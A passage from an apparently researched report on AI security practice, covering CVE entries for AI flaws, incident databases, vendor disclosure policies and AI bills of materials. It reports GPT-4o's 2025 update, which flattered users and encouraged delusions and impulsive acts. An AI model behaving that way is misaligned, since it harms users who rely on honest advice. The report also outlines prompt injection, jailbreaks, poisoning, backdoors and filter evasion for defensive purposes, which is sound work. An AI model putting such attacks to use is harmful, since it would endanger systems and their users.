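A year after EchoLeak, Microsoft published CVE-2026-42824, another entry for the same product. The new entry, *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (2026), has the same title as the EchoLeak entry and also describes command injection that lets an outsider obtain information over a network. The description is too brief to tell whether the two flaws worked in the same way, but it confirms that the 2025 fix hadn't removed every way for an outsider to get data out of Copilot.

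### An update that flattered its users

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The update had passed OpenAI's tests. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) reports that users soon complained of excessive flattery and that the model supported delusions and destructive ideas. Researchers call this sycophancy. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) acknowledges that the model also fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions, which could endanger users' mental health.

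OpenAI began to withdraw the update on 28 April, three days after releasing it. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week at the time, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*. Nobody knows how many of them acted on bad advice from the updated model.

All four of the usual security practices would have correctly given a clean result. There was no attacker, no vulnerable library and no data leak. A CVE entry would have served no purpose, since there was no security policy to violate and OpenAI could replace the model for everybody without any action from users.

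The tests of the model's behaviour missed the problem. Users noticed the change within days, so the fault can't have been so rare that the tests missed it just because there were too few of them. A test detects flattery only if someone has decided to measure it. Asking people which answers they like best could even hide the problem, since many people like to be flattered.

OpenAI was able to limit the damage because it still had the earlier version of the model and could restore it, as software companies have long done after a faulty release. Willison (2025) compared OpenAI's explanation to a good report on a service outage, except that the fault was in an AI's personality. For this kind of problem, such a report is probably more useful to other developers than a CVE entry, because it can explain how the tests missed the behaviour.

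### Why the cases can't give a rate

Each of these cases is well known because something went wrong that the usual checks hadn't prevented. The checks will fail in nearly every case chosen this way, however well they work in general. If a scanner finds an open Ray server and an administrator closes it the same afternoon, nobody writes a case report. We therefore can't use these cases to estimate what share of problems a check catches.

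Readers also can't tell from these cases how many similar problems are still hidden. The public learned about PoisonGPT because its makers announced it. A publisher who changed one fact in a model and kept quiet might never appear in a collection of cases.

Measuring the harm from false confidence would require counting the companies that scanned a server, believed the clean result, and then suffered an attack they would otherwise have prevented. None of the accounts includes that number, though for ShadowRay there is at least a count of exposed servers. Few companies publish their scan results after an attack, so what the usual checks would have reported in each case is mostly an inference from how the tools work.

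The sources also have commercial interests. Mithril Security, where Huynh and Hardouin worked, was about to launch a tool for tracing where models come from, and Palo Alto Networks, Aim and Oligo sell protection against the kinds of attack they described. This is a better reason to doubt their estimates of scale than their explanations of how the attacks worked. Oligo, for example, valued the machines that might have been compromised at almost a billion dollars, but that figure could include many that were not.

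A company can learn more by checking its own systems for these problems. It can test whether any of its Ray servers respond to requests from outside its network, search its code for places that request a model without specifying a revision, and compare the hashes of the models it has downloaded with those of the originals. Before it replaces a chatbot's model, it can give the old and new models the same set of bad ideas and see which one praises them more readily.

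## What vulnerability lists and AI databases record

Case reports can't show how common a kind of flaw is. Vulnerability lists give some indication, because they contain many thousands of entries that anyone can sort and count. But the counts depend heavily on which flaws a list accepts and who bothers to report them.

### How many CVE entries concern AI

*AI-related Vulnerabilities within CVEs* (Maugeri, 2025) classifies about 128,000 CVE entries from 2021 to 2025. About 1,340 (1.05%) were ordinary flaws in the AI supply chain, and about 670 (0.52%) involved attacks on AI itself. The rest were unrelated to AI.

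Maugeri used language models to classify the entries, with one proposing a category and another criticising the proposal. Even rare mistakes matter in a category this small. If the models had wrongly labelled one in 400 of the unrelated entries as attacks on AI, those mistakes would make up nearly half of the 670. Missed attacks would make the count too low, and some are easy to miss because many CVE descriptions are only a sentence or two long. Maugeri recommends giving the models the full advisories.

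TrendAI's *Fault Lines in the AI Ecosystem*, a security vendor's report, lists 2,130 AI-related entries for 2025, more than Maugeri found for 2021 to 2025 combined. They made up 4.42% of all entries that year. The main reason for the difference is probably that TrendAI's definition includes graphics processors and other AI hardware, which account for 51.4% of its AI entries since 2018. A memory bug in an Nvidia driver can therefore count as an AI flaw, although the same bug would exist on a computer that had never run a model.

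On either definition, most of the entries concern the software and hardware around models. This could be because attacks on models are rare, or because they seldom result in an entry. Suppliers often don't assign identifiers to flaws on their own servers. If 1,000 companies each found a prompt injection flaw in their own hosted assistant and quietly fixed it, the list might not gain any entries. NVIDIA's proposal to keep nearly all model flaws off the list would lower the count further without making any model safer.

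Maugeri noticed more effort to disclose attacks on AI from 2024 onwards. The increase is hard to interpret because the number of entries rises when researchers start looking for a kind of flaw, whether or not the flaw has become more common.

### What developers discuss and attackers exploit

Developers often discuss a problem in public before anyone requests a CVE identifier, if anyone ever does. In *Securing the AI Supply Chain*, Nguyen, Le and Babar (2026) collected 2.2 million discussions about AI projects from Hugging Face and GitHub. Only about 1% contained an obvious security keyword, so they trained a classifier to find security discussions that didn't. This brought the total to 312,868, though in a manually checked sample, 13% of the posts the classifier had selected weren't about security.

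Only 320 of the discussions, about 0.1%, linked to a CVE identifier. That share is a poor measure of how many AI vulnerabilities the CVE list covers, because Nguyen and colleagues define security very broadly, to include accidents that make a system unavailable. Their most common category is incompatible software, such as a program that crashes because it doesn't recognise a file type. Most people would call that a bug rather than a vulnerability, and the CVE Program usually would too.

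The researchers then read 753 of the posts and labelled the problems and solutions in each. They applied 1,284 labels to problems with software and external tools, and 241 to problems with models and data. The posts contained about one solution for every two problems with software and tools, but only about one for every six with models and data. These ratios are rough because a single fix can address several problems, but they fit the experiments on poisoned data and jailbreaks, in which nobody had a patch to apply. Developers usually worked around a model's faults by changing the prompt or filtering the output. Some found that these filters gave poor protection; for example, misspelled words could fool one prompt injection detector.

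The study covers only open-source projects, and people may discuss a crash in public more readily than a data leak. But attackers also exploit the ordinary software around models. In September 2026, CISA added seven flaws to its catalogue of exploited vulnerabilities. According to eSecurity Planet's *CISA Adds 7 Exploited Flaws as Attackers Target AI Infrastructure* (2026), the affected products included LiteLLM, a gateway that connects applications to language models, and Kestra, which automates workflows. More general products were also affected, such as the web framework Starlette and equipment from the firewall maker SonicWall. A company that stopped patching such products to concentrate on preventing jailbreaks would make a serious mistake.

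Patching isn't enough either. The security company Wiz found 3,074 LiteLLM gateways reachable from the internet, and 294 of them accepted the example administrator key "sk-1234", according to The Hacker News' *Nearly 1 in 10 Exposed LiteLLM Gateways Accepted the Example "sk-1234" Admin Key* (2026). An intruder could use that key to get the gateway owner's keys for paid AI services. A scanner that only compares version numbers would miss this, as it would miss the open Ray servers.

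### Which flaws AI companies accept

Someone who finds a flaw in an AI product normally reports it to the company that makes it. The company's disclosure policy lists where to send reports and which flaws the company will consider. Some companies also pay for valid reports through a bug bounty.

Piao, Li and Woods (2025), in *Abuse Risks are Often Inherent to Product Features*, examined the policies of 264 AI vendors from lists of AI products by the market research firm Gartner. Of these vendors, 36% had no public way to report any flaw, and only 48 (18%) mentioned AI flaws in their policies. The researchers extracted 422 passages about AI from those 48 policies and sorted them by topic. To test the method, two of them separately coded the same 100 passages. Their agreement was high, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.816, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

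The table shows how often the policies explicitly accepted or excluded some of the flaws.

| Type of flaw | Accepted | Excluded |
|---|---|---|
| Unauthorised access to data | 9 | 0 |
| Copying a model (model extraction) | 9 | 1 |
| Data poisoning | 6 | 1 |
| Prompt injection | 10 | 4 |
| Harmful or insecure output | 10 | 12 |
| Jailbreaking | 3 | 8 |
| Hallucination | 1 | 6 |

Vendors are most willing to accept reports of flaws that would be security problems in any product. They also welcome reports of attacks that could copy a model, probably because the model is valuable property. However, the figures are small, and the largest group of vendors, 115 of the 264, had a way to report flaws but didn't mention AI. Such a vendor might well accept a report of a prompt injection attack that leaked a customer's data, simply because it leaked data.

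The most common reason for excluding a flaw was that it had no demonstrable effect on security. Several vendors said the behaviour was expected of a language model, and two said they couldn't patch it. Google said it excluded jailbreaks because a jailbreak affects only the user's own session and because fully preventing them may be impossible.

These limits are sensible for a bug bounty, because a company that paid for every jailbreak would pay repeatedly for the same unsolved problem. Vendors can also exclude a flaw from rewards without ignoring it, and a few had a separate channel for reports about AI. But the limits affect which flaws appear in public lists. Piao and colleagues linked 320 entries in the AI Incident Database to vendors and found that most incidents concerned harmful or misleading content, which is the type of flaw that vendors are least likely to accept as a vulnerability.

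The policies date from August 2025 or earlier, and vendors were changing them quickly. At least 20 vendors made AI-related changes in 2024. So the counts are a better guide to how vendors think about AI flaws than to what any one company accepts now.

### AI as a finder of flaws

The CVE Program has recently paid more attention to AI that finds bugs in ordinary software than to flaws in AI. In July 2026 it held an online forum on the subject, and more than 700 people from 70 countries registered. According to notes from the CVE Program (2026), some participants said they were receiving at least ten times as many vulnerability reports as before, many of them duplicates or false alarms. Risks in AI systems came up only briefly in survey answers, where some participants mentioned prompt attacks and data leaks.

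The program has also designed a trial in which leading AI companies would assign CVE identifiers to flaws that their models discover. Under the CVE Program's *Frontier AI Researcher CVE Numbering Authorities (CNAs) Pilot*, a person must validate each finding, and the company must provide evidence that others can reproduce. If the product's supplier doesn't belong to the program, the AI company can publish an entry after 72 hours unless another member has already done so. The program will review the six-month trial when it ends.

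This work may add a great many entries to the list, presumably most of them about ordinary software. That would affect any figure that gives AI flaws as a share of the total. If the number of ordinary entries doubled and nothing else changed, Maugeri's 0.52% would fall to about 0.26%, even though attackers would have as many ways to attack AI as before.

### Databases built for AI

Several organisations have set up databases for failures that the CVE list leaves out. *Practice-Informed, Practice-Ready* (Bieringer, McGregor and colleagues, 2024, since updated) compared nine of these databases as of July 2026. The table shows the five most relevant to a defender and the much larger monitor run by the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries.

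| Database | Entries | Main sources | Links to CVE |
|---|---|---|---|
| OECD AI Incidents Monitor | over 16,600 | News and research papers | No |
| Huntr | over 2,300 | Reports from registered users | Yes |
| AI Risk Database | over 2,000 | Reports from registered users | Yes |
| AI Vulnerability Database (AVID) | over 1,500 | News and research papers | Yes |
| AI Incident Database | over 1,500 | News and research papers | No |
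| MITRE ATLAS case studies | 31 | News and research papers | Yes |

The databases' sizes are not comparable because each database counts something different. An entry in the AI Incident Database is an alleged harm, or near harm, in which an AI system played a part. The OECD also records hazards, events that could plausibly lead to harm. *A pragmatic classification framework for AI incident monitoring* (2026) warns researchers to examine how each database works before using it to count anything. Counts within one database also depend on the unit. In March 2026, the AI Incident Database had 5,499 reports of 1,366 incidents, because several news stories often covered the same event.

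Huntr is the most useful of these for someone who has to keep systems patched. It is a bug bounty platform, so its entries come from people who have found a specific flaw that others can reproduce. Bieringer and colleagues classify its contents as ordinary security flaws rather than AI security flaws. It therefore helps with the software around a model but provides very little information about the model itself.

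The AI Incident Database is better for planning. A hospital that wants to use an AI system to prioritise patients could look up what has gone wrong with similar systems elsewhere and test for those problems. It couldn't use the database to check whether a particular version of a product is safe. The entries come mostly from news coverage, which favours dramatic failures and well-known companies. *Cyber Threat Intelligence for Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Krawczyk, Szczepkowski and colleagues, 2026) found that editors reliably fill in basic details, such as the date and the organisation using the system, but often leave out the optional categories for the type of harm and its technical cause.

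MITRE's ATLAS is mainly a catalogue of the methods attackers use against AI systems, such as poisoning a model's training data. Its 31 case studies show how attackers or researchers have combined these methods. A red team can use the catalogue to check that it hasn't overlooked a whole class of attack. MITRE also has a form for reporting attacks on any vendor's AI systems, and has announced a scheme for sharing information about incidents. The scheme could reveal attacks that never reach the news, but only if victims choose to report them.

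Combining databases doesn't remove these biases. *Incident-Data Robustness Analysis of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM Applications (2026)* (2026) uses 7,714 incidents to examine a well-known ranking of risks in applications built on language models. Of the 6,639 incidents with a usable label, 6,297 (95%) come from three databases of software flaws, including the CVE list. The other 342 come from a collection of AI harms and controversies. A ranking based on how often each risk appears in those records would largely reflect what software suppliers publish.

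### Why AVID has both 40 entries and 1,500

AVID, run by the US nonprofit AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance, was meant to cover AI failures more broadly than the CVE list does. Bieringer and colleagues report that it has more than 1,500 entries. But Krawczyk and colleagues, writing a few months earlier, counted 40 vulnerabilities and ten reports, and *Standardised schema and taxonomy for AI incident databases in critical digital infrastructure* (2025) also reports about 40 vulnerabilities.

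AVID has two kinds of record. A report describes one concrete occurrence of a failure, with evidence, while a vulnerability is a failure that recurs. All 40 vulnerabilities date from 2022 and 2023. When AVID's developers relaunched the database, they added no vulnerabilities because, as Majumdar explains in *What's New in AVID*, specialists still disagree about what an AI vulnerability is. They did add 277 reports, which would bring the total to about 330. They planned to add more every week or two, so later reports presumably account for the rest of the 1,500.

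Far fewer than 1,500 separate flaws may lie behind those records. The first 58 reports with 2026 identifiers all correspond to CVE entries. These are useful to have in one place, and they include four ways to evade or crash PickleScan, the model file scanner. But a company that already scans for CVEs should know about them. (Bieringer and colleagues list news and research papers as AVID's sources, which suits its older records better than these.)

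Other reports come from automated tests. At least 51 of them record the results of running garak, a free program that tries prepared attacks on language models, against a single model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Fifteen of those use essentially the same attack, which encodes text, for example in Morse code or Braille. AVID labels these reports "Measurement", which means that somebody ran a test and recorded a score. It has a separate label, "Detection", for scores bad enough to cross a threshold. Someone who avoided the model with the most reports would be penalising a developer whose model had simply been through more tests.

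### Reporting flaws that need no attacker

In ordinary software security, a researcher who finds a vulnerability tells the supplier privately and gives it time to prepare a fix before either publishes the details. This is called coordinated disclosure. In 2024, Cattell and Ghosh proposed a similar process for AI flaws in general. As Bieringer and colleagues point out, a flaw in this sense requires neither an attacker nor a vulnerability. For example, a model that systematically gives worse medical advice to women would have such a flaw.

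Cattell and Ghosh propose that an independent panel settle disputes about whether something is a flaw. The panel would need a standard to judge by. CVE entries are judged against a security policy, even an unwritten one, while AI flaws could be judged against what the developer has said the model is for. This is why the proposal includes a more detailed kind of model card. But if a developer promises very little, the panel would have few grounds for calling anything a flaw.

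Every language model gives some wrong answers, and a process that treated each one as a flaw would also receive more reports than it could handle. A useful report would have to show a pattern, with enough examples for the developer to measure how often the problem occurs and whether a new version has reduced it. This is more work than demonstrating a buffer overflow, where one crash may be enough proof.

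Someone who wants to report an AI flaw must first decide where to send it. *FLARE-AI* (2026) lists separate forms for ATLAS, AVID, the AI Incident Database and several others, including a Mozilla bug bounty. The person could reasonably send the same report to three of them, or decide not to report the flaw at all.

A common format would at least make reports easier to share. Bieringer and colleagues developed one for AI security incidents after interviewing 12 experts. It keeps vulnerabilities and incidents in separate but linked records, because one vulnerability can cause many incidents and one incident can involve several vulnerabilities. The vulnerability record covers the exact version of the model, its intended use, and the origins of its data, weights and code. The incident record covers what access the attacker had, which defences were in place, what harm followed, and whether other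 systems might be at risk. In late 2025, the European standards body ETSI chose this format as the basis for a reporting standard.

The record of existing defences could be especially valuable. If 50 companies reported successful attacks and 40 of them had been relying on the same prompt injection detector, that could point to a weakness that the detector's own test results might not reveal. Confirming the weakness would require knowing how widely companies use the detector, since a popular product will appear in many incident reports even if it works well.

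In a trial, three people used the format to label five incidents. On average, the labels they had in common made up 71% of all the labels they used. This is encouraging, but the sample is tiny and the labelers helped design the format. Some experts complained that the format was bureaucratic and that it called for facts a reporter might not know or want to share. The published version also leaves out AI agents. Several of the same researchers are working with others on that gap, and *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026) deals with reporting for compromised agents.

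The format includes the attacker's intent, to confirm that an incident was about security. It would therefore not cover OpenAI's update that made GPT-4o flatter users. Cattell and Ghosh's proposal would cover that update, but the proposal is not backed by a comparable standard.

### Scoring how serious an AI flaw is

A security team with hundreds of flaws to fix usually starts with those that have the highest severity scores. The standard score, CVSS, is awkward to apply to AI. When Spring and colleagues wrote an entry for gradient descent, it scored 10.0, the maximum. OWASP, a nonprofit best known for its lists of common security risks, is developing an alternative called AIVSS (AI Vulnerability Scoring System). It adjusts a CVSS score for features of AI agents, such as how independently an agent can act and which tools it can use.

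Suppose two shops use the same model in their assistants, and both assistants are vulnerable to the same hidden instruction. One assistant can only answer questions about opening hours, while the other can issue refunds without approval. The second shop has a much more serious problem, even though the flaw in the model is identical. A database therefore can't publish one severity score that suits every company. Each company has to work out its own score, which requires knowing what its agents are allowed to do.

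A score also needs to reflect how often the attack works. Piao and colleagues report that Google assesses both the probability and the impact of an AI abuse problem, and that Microsoft has its own severity table for AI flaws. Scores from different vendors may therefore not mean the same thing.

### One flaw from report to remedy

In March 2022, a Twitter user pointed out a bias in a popular version of DistilBERT, available on Hugging Face, that classifies English text as positive or negative. The model's classification of the neutral sentence "This film was filmed in [country]" depended on the country named. The developers later described the bias in the model card, and in 2025 it was recorded as report AVID-2025-R0002.

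This flaw would not belong on the CVE list, because it involves no attack and no security policy. The AVID report, which Krawczyk and colleagues reproduce, gives the model's full name, describes the problem in two sentences and mentions India and Iraq as examples. It classifies the flaw as an ethics risk, under bias and group fairness, and assigns it to the deployment stage. It doesn't give a severity score, a fixed version or a measure of the bias.

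Suppose a travel company uses this model to sort customers' reviews so that staff can answer the negative ones first. An employee who reads the report can search the company's software for the model's name, though this may take some effort because few companies keep a complete list of the models they use. If the employee finds the model, they can test it by putting the name of each country the company serves into the report's sentence and comparing the model's scores.

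If the scores differ enough to change the order of the reviews, the company could switch to another model, replace country names with a neutral word before the text reaches the model, or train the model further on balanced examples. It can then run the same test again to see whether the difference has shrunk. It should also test other sentences, because a fix that works for film reviews could fail for hotel reviews.

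By contrast, another AVID report covers Langflow, a tool for building AI applications. A defender can learn from the title alone that versions before 1.3.0 let anyone run code on a Langflow server without logging in. The company only needs to check its version and upgrade. A scanner can check the version automatically, and because the flaw has a CVE identifier, the company could have learned about it without AVID.

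So AVID is most useful for flaws like the one in DistilBERT, where it offers something the CVE list doesn't, but it takes much more work to use. Somebody has to read the report, turn it into a test and decide how much bias is acceptable. Jailbreak reports take similar effort. A company can add the published jailbreaks to its own tests, but resisting those is weak evidence that a model will resist new ones.

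The travel company would learn almost nothing from finding no report about its model. In January 2025, Hugging Face had 687,653 models with at least one download and one "like". Even if each of AVID's 1,500 entries described a different one of them, the database would cover about 0.2%. Coverage is probably higher for the most popular models, but even there an entry exists only if somebody noticed a problem and reported it. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), which records failures of AI agents, doesn't treat a missing link to a CVE entry as evidence that no such entry exists. A company can likewise avoid treating a missing report as evidence that a model has no problem, and run the country test on whichever model it uses, with or without a report.

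## What an AI bill of materials can establish

The travel company that sorted its reviews with DistilBERT could act on the report of bias in DistilBERT only if it knew it was using the model. It could learn this from an AI bill of materials (AIBOM), which extends a software bill of materials (SBOM) to cover a system's models and datasets and how they were produced.

### Matching components against known flaws

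An SBOM becomes useful when somebody compares it with a list of flaws. Each component has an identifier that a scanner can look up, so if an SBOM lists Ollama 0.17.0, the scanner can find CVE-2026-7482. Suppliers can also publish notices that a flaw in a listed component doesn't affect their product. CISA and its partners say these notices save customers unnecessary work.

Even for ordinary software, matching components to known flaws is only as reliable as the component list. *Poking Around in the Dark* (2026) points out that missing or misidentified components lead to missed flaws or false alarms. *A Survey on Mapping Digital Systems with Bill of Materials* (2026) reports an evaluation in which no SBOM tool could supply identifiers and licences for every component of a project.

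For weights and datasets, the problem is instead a shortage of vulnerability records to check against, even when a model has a good identifier. The CVE list has few entries for models or datasets, and AVID's reports cover at most a tiny share of the models on Hugging Face.

Version numbers don't help much in matching a model to known flaws. Someone who fine-tunes a model usually publishes it under a new name, so a vulnerability database entry for the original won't match the copy, even if the copy has inherited the flaw. When a scanner finds no known flaws in a model's weights, the reason is usually that the database has no entry for that model.

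### What the G7 agencies ask for

In May 2026 the G7 Cybersecurity Working Group (2026), which brings together the G7 countries' cybersecurity agencies, published minimum elements for an "SBOM for AI". The document lists 50 elements in seven groups, in addition to those for an ordinary SBOM.

| Group | Elements | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| The record itself | 10 | Author, date, signature |
| The whole system | 9 | Components, data flows, intended use |
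| Models | 13 | Producer, version, hash, training methods, licence |
| Datasets | 10 | Origin, hash, sensitivity, licence |
| Infrastructure | 2 | Supporting software and hardware |
| Security | 4 | Protective measures, links to known flaws |
| Performance | 2 | Robustness tests, uptime |

The model's description should include its lineage, such as the earlier model that its producer fine-tuned. A dataset's provenance covers who created it and how they collected and processed the data. Some elements, including training methods, can link to a document, which a person can read but a scanner can't do much with. Adapters and compression have no separate elements, though an author could describe both under other headings.

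None of this is mandatory. The working group also says that an SBOM for AI is not sufficient by itself and that organisations need to connect it to tools such as vulnerability scanners. Scanners can check the libraries listed in the SBOM, but vulnerability databases have few entries for model weights.

The two main SBOM formats can both represent models and data. CycloneDX lists a model as a component of type "machine-learning-model" and a dataset as a component of type "data". SPDX 3.0 has separate profiles for AI and for datasets, and can record that a model was trained on a particular dataset. *TAIBOM* (Safronov, McCaigue and colleagues, 2025) objects that neither format cryptographically links a model's weights to the data and code used to produce them. It also describes SPDX as treating datasets like any other file, which fits older versions better than 3.0.

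Nathanson, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *AI Bill of Materials and Beyond*, compared two formats, SPDX 3.0 and CycloneDX 1.6, with 41 fields that they considered important for a model's security. SPDX had counterparts for many of the fields on identity and test results, while CycloneDX had few beyond basic identity. Neither had a standard place for the rules on which file types a loader may open, or for the results of probing the model for backdoors. Whoever writes a bill of materials can add custom fields in either format, but another company's software won't be able to interpret them.

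### The record for one model

Suppose a shop fine-tunes an open-weight model to answer customers' questions. It trains a LoRA adapter, which is a small set of added weights, then merges the adapter into the original model and compresses the result. The table shows the core of the shop's AIBOM, with invented hashes cut to four characters.

| Part | Hash | Origin |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | a41c | Publisher's page on Hugging Face, exact revision |
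| Base model's training data | none | Withheld by the publisher |
| Dataset A, past customer conversations | 77be | The shop's own records |
| Dataset B, public questions and answers | 09d3 | A university's website, version 1.2 |
| Adapter | c5f0 | Training on 77be and 09d3, starting from a41c |
| Merged model | e812 | a41c plus c5f0, with the merging tool's name and version |
| Compressed model | 5b6d | e812, with the compression tool's name, version and settings |

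The last row describes the file the shop runs. Each later row gives the hashes of the parts that went into it, so anyone with the record can trace 5b6d back to a41c. The second row follows a rule in the 2026 minimum elements for ordinary SBOMs, under which the author should say whether missing information is unknown or withheld.

### Four questions for the record

The record gives the shop a reliable way to check that the file on its server is the one it approved. An employee computes the file's hash and compares it with the recorded hash, 5b6d. A change of even one byte would produce a different hash. Checking the base model's hash instead wouldn't be enough, because compressing a model can change its behaviour. The shop should also hash the small files that come with the weights, such as the template that arranges a conversation into a prompt. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications*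 (2026) describes an attack that works because defenders often sign the weights but not these files. Signing and checking the whole bundle prevents this attack.

An AI bill of materials gives an only partly reliable account of where the file came from. The shop can check the last two steps, merging and compressing, by repeating them, since the same files, tools and settings should normally give the same hashes. But an outsider has to trust the shop's account of how it trained the adapter, and the shop has to trust the publisher's account of how it made the base model.

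An AI bill of materials can help the shop check whether its model was trained on a dataset that has since been recalled. Such recalls are a realistic prospect. *AIBoMGen* (Vandendriessche, Thijsman and colleagues, 2026) cites a Stanford investigation that found images of child sexual abuse in LAION-5B, an open image dataset. If the university withdraws dataset B, a search for its hash, 09d3, leads to the adapter and from there to the compressed model, and the shop can retrain the adapter without B. The record doesn't show whether the base model's publisher also used B. The search would also miss a copy of B with one line removed, because that copy has a different hash. A match therefore reliably shows that B was used, but if there is no match, the shop learns only that B isn't among the parts it knows about.

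The record does not show whether the model contains a backdoor. If the base model had one when its publisher released it, a41c is the hash of a model with a backdoor, every row in the table is still correct, and the record contains no sign of the backdoor.

The record becomes useful once someone else finds the backdoor. If a researcher announces that a41c has one, the shop can immediately see from the record that its assistant derives from that model. The shop then has to test whether the backdoor survived the fine-tuning and compression.

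### What a signature proves

Comparing hashes works only if the correct hash comes from a source that an attacker can't alter. A publisher can ensure this by signing the hash. Under a standard from the Open Source Security Foundation, the publisher hashes each file in the model's folder and signs the hashes together. Many software publishers use Sigstore, which ties a short-lived key to an account the publisher already has and records the signature in a public log. The user recomputes the hash and verifies the signature, as *Sentry* (2025) explains.

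*What You Sign Is Not What You Run* (2026) notes that NVIDIA signs all the models it publishes in its NGC catalogue. But *Cold-Start Model Delivery in Kubernetes Inference Serving* (2026) found that enforcing signature checks when a server downloads a model is still a manual job, and a signature offers no protection if nobody checks it.

A valid signature proves that someone with the publisher's key signed exactly these files and that nobody has changed them since. This would help against an attacker who takes over an abandoned model name, because the attacker wouldn't have the old publisher's key. It doesn't prove that the publisher is honest or has kept the key safe. It also doesn't identify the site that supplied the file. *Cryptographic Registry Provenance* (2026) points out that if a publisher uploads a signed file to two sites, both copies have the same signature.

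A signed AIBOM has the same limits. CISA and its partners explain that the author's signature on an SBOM gives assurance about who signed it and whether anyone has altered it, but accuracy and completeness need other checks. If the shop signs a record that leaves out a third dataset, the signature will still verify. The customer could at least prove who made the false statement, which matters in a contract dispute.

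Signatures also don't carry over to new files. Once the shop compresses a signed model, the publisher's signature no longer matches, so the shop has to sign the compressed model itself.

### Three pilots at one laboratory

Nathanson and colleagues tried to make AIBOMs work at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory and changed their approach twice. Their first pilot, Smurf, produced a thorough form with ten categories, from training data to ethical considerations. They found that a complete form didn't give them a better understanding of the model's security. Many answers depended on publisher statements they couldn't verify, and filling in the form by hand took too much work to repeat for many models.

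In the second pilot, OPAL, the team used the form on the laboratory's own AI platform and completed it for Meta's Llama 3.3 models. Many questions required information that Meta hadn't published. The team concluded that each question should address a specific threat, that answers should include their source and a level of confidence, and that "Undisclosed by publisher" should be an acceptable answer. They also wanted separate questions for developers, who know about the training, and for the organisations that run the model, which know about the servers. More broadly, they concluded that a list of ingredients can't show how they combine to create a vulnerability.

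The third pilot, AIRS, therefore replaced most of the form with automatic tests. In a trial on a compressed version of OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b, it accepted an intact safetensors file, blocked a file in an unsafe format and rejected a file with one altered byte. These results are expected from a hash check and a list of permitted formats, but they show that a program can produce this part of the record without relying on anyone's unverified claims.

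The tests of the model itself were much weaker. One probe looked for contaminated data by measuring how well the model predicted various texts. At a setting that should falsely flag 5% of clean items, it caught half of the contaminated ones. In a control test where the probe did no better overall than guessing, the corresponding figure was 26.7%, although guessing should give about 5%. With only 30 samples, these figures are too noisy to rely on. Nathanson and colleagues use the probes to decide what to investigate, not to approve a model.

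The pilots are good evidence of what goes wrong when people fill in these forms, since the team had strong reason to want its first design to succeed. But they come from a single laboratory, and nobody measured whether any version made the laboratory's systems safer.

### Records made during training

A developer's account of how it trained a model is more convincing if somebody else recorded the training. AIBoMGen, a prototype from Ghent University and the research institute imec, does this by running the training itself. The developer uploads a dataset, a model and settings, but can't run any other code on the platform. The platform trains the model, hashes all the inputs and outputs, and signs the resulting AIBOM with its own key.

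Producing the record took about 0.4 seconds, whether the training took 13 seconds or almost four minutes. These were small jobs on a single computer. Hashing a file requires reading all of it, so this would take longer for a large model, but probably still very little time compared with the training.

The main drawback is limited flexibility. The prototype supports only certain tasks in TensorFlow, a machine learning framework, and many developers rely on their own training programs. The prototype's record also stops at the end of training, so it wouldn't cover the shop's merging and compression. Customers have to trust the platform instead of the developer, and anyone who stole the platform's signing key could forge records.

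Vandendriessche and colleagues say that poisoned data in a valid format will get past AIBoMGen, because it doesn't check the quality or intent of the data. AIBoMGen would give the shop a much stronger answer to its second question but wouldn't change the answer to its fourth.

TAIBOM, from the University of Oxford and the company NquiringMinds, aims to cover more of a model's life cycle. It links signed statements about the data, the training code, the weights and the program that runs the model. If a library used for training turns out to have a serious flaw, people can use these links to find every model trained with it. An ordinary SBOM for the finished product might not list that library.

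Safronov and colleagues also present TAIBOM as a way to detect data poisoning. It can detect poison added after the owner has signed the dataset, because the hash will no longer match, but not poison that was already there, such as text from an attacker's web pages that a developer collected. They acknowledge that "trusted" doesn't necessarily mean "secure", and they leave to future work a procedure for withdrawing statements about a component that turns out to be bad, which a recall depends on.

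Another proposal is to sign only samples of very large datasets. If a random 1% of data blocks have signed hashes, an attacker who alters a single block has a 99% chance of escaping detection. Altering 250 blocks lowers that chance to about 8%. Sampling is therefore better at detecting widespread changes than small, concentrated ones.

### How complete AIBOMs are

In *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness*, Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026) generated AIBOMs for 97,940 Hugging Face models with more than 100 downloads each. They used a free OWASP tool that fills in a CycloneDX record from a model's public page and scores the record's completeness out of 100. The average score was 54.3, and no model scored above 68.7.

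| Information | Share of AIBOMs that had it |
|---|---|
| Name, version and identifier | 100% |
| Licence | 73% |
| Any training dataset | 39% |
| Technical limitations | 17% |
| Safety risk assessment | 10% |
| Description with real content | 0.2% |

Almost every record had something in the description field, but only 211 of the descriptions were more than a placeholder. A tool that only checks whether the field is empty would have passed nearly all the records. The dataset figure also overstates how much the pages disclose, because a page that names one fine-tuning dataset counts even if it leaves out all of the base model's training data.

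The tool may have caused some of the gaps. None of the 97,940 records had an entry for intended use, although many model pages on Hugging Face have a section on it. The tool probably failed to extract it, and Erfan and colleagues acknowledge that the tool's design may affect which fields appear. The records also don't include any that suppliers prepared for paying customers, and those might be better.

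The total score has little to do with security. A fifth of it comes from basic fields that every record had, and Erfan and colleagues don't report a field for a hash of the weights. A record could therefore score well and still leave the shop unable to answer its first question. Erfan and colleagues warn users not to assume that an AIBOM is complete just because it exists.

Better tools could fill some of the gaps. *AIGen* (2026) describes a tool that takes structured facts from a developer's own systems and has a language model write the rest. In early tests on eight projects, the structured fields were highly accurate, but the written parts still had problems. Fluent text from a language model could also make an empty description harder to spot.

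### Why suppliers would or wouldn't produce them

Many of the missing facts exist, but only the supplier has them. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo for the US think tank the Institute for Security and Technology, examines what would persuade suppliers to share them. Friedman led the US government's work on SBOMs for years, so he has long believed in the general approach, but he and Leiserson are frank about the obstacles.

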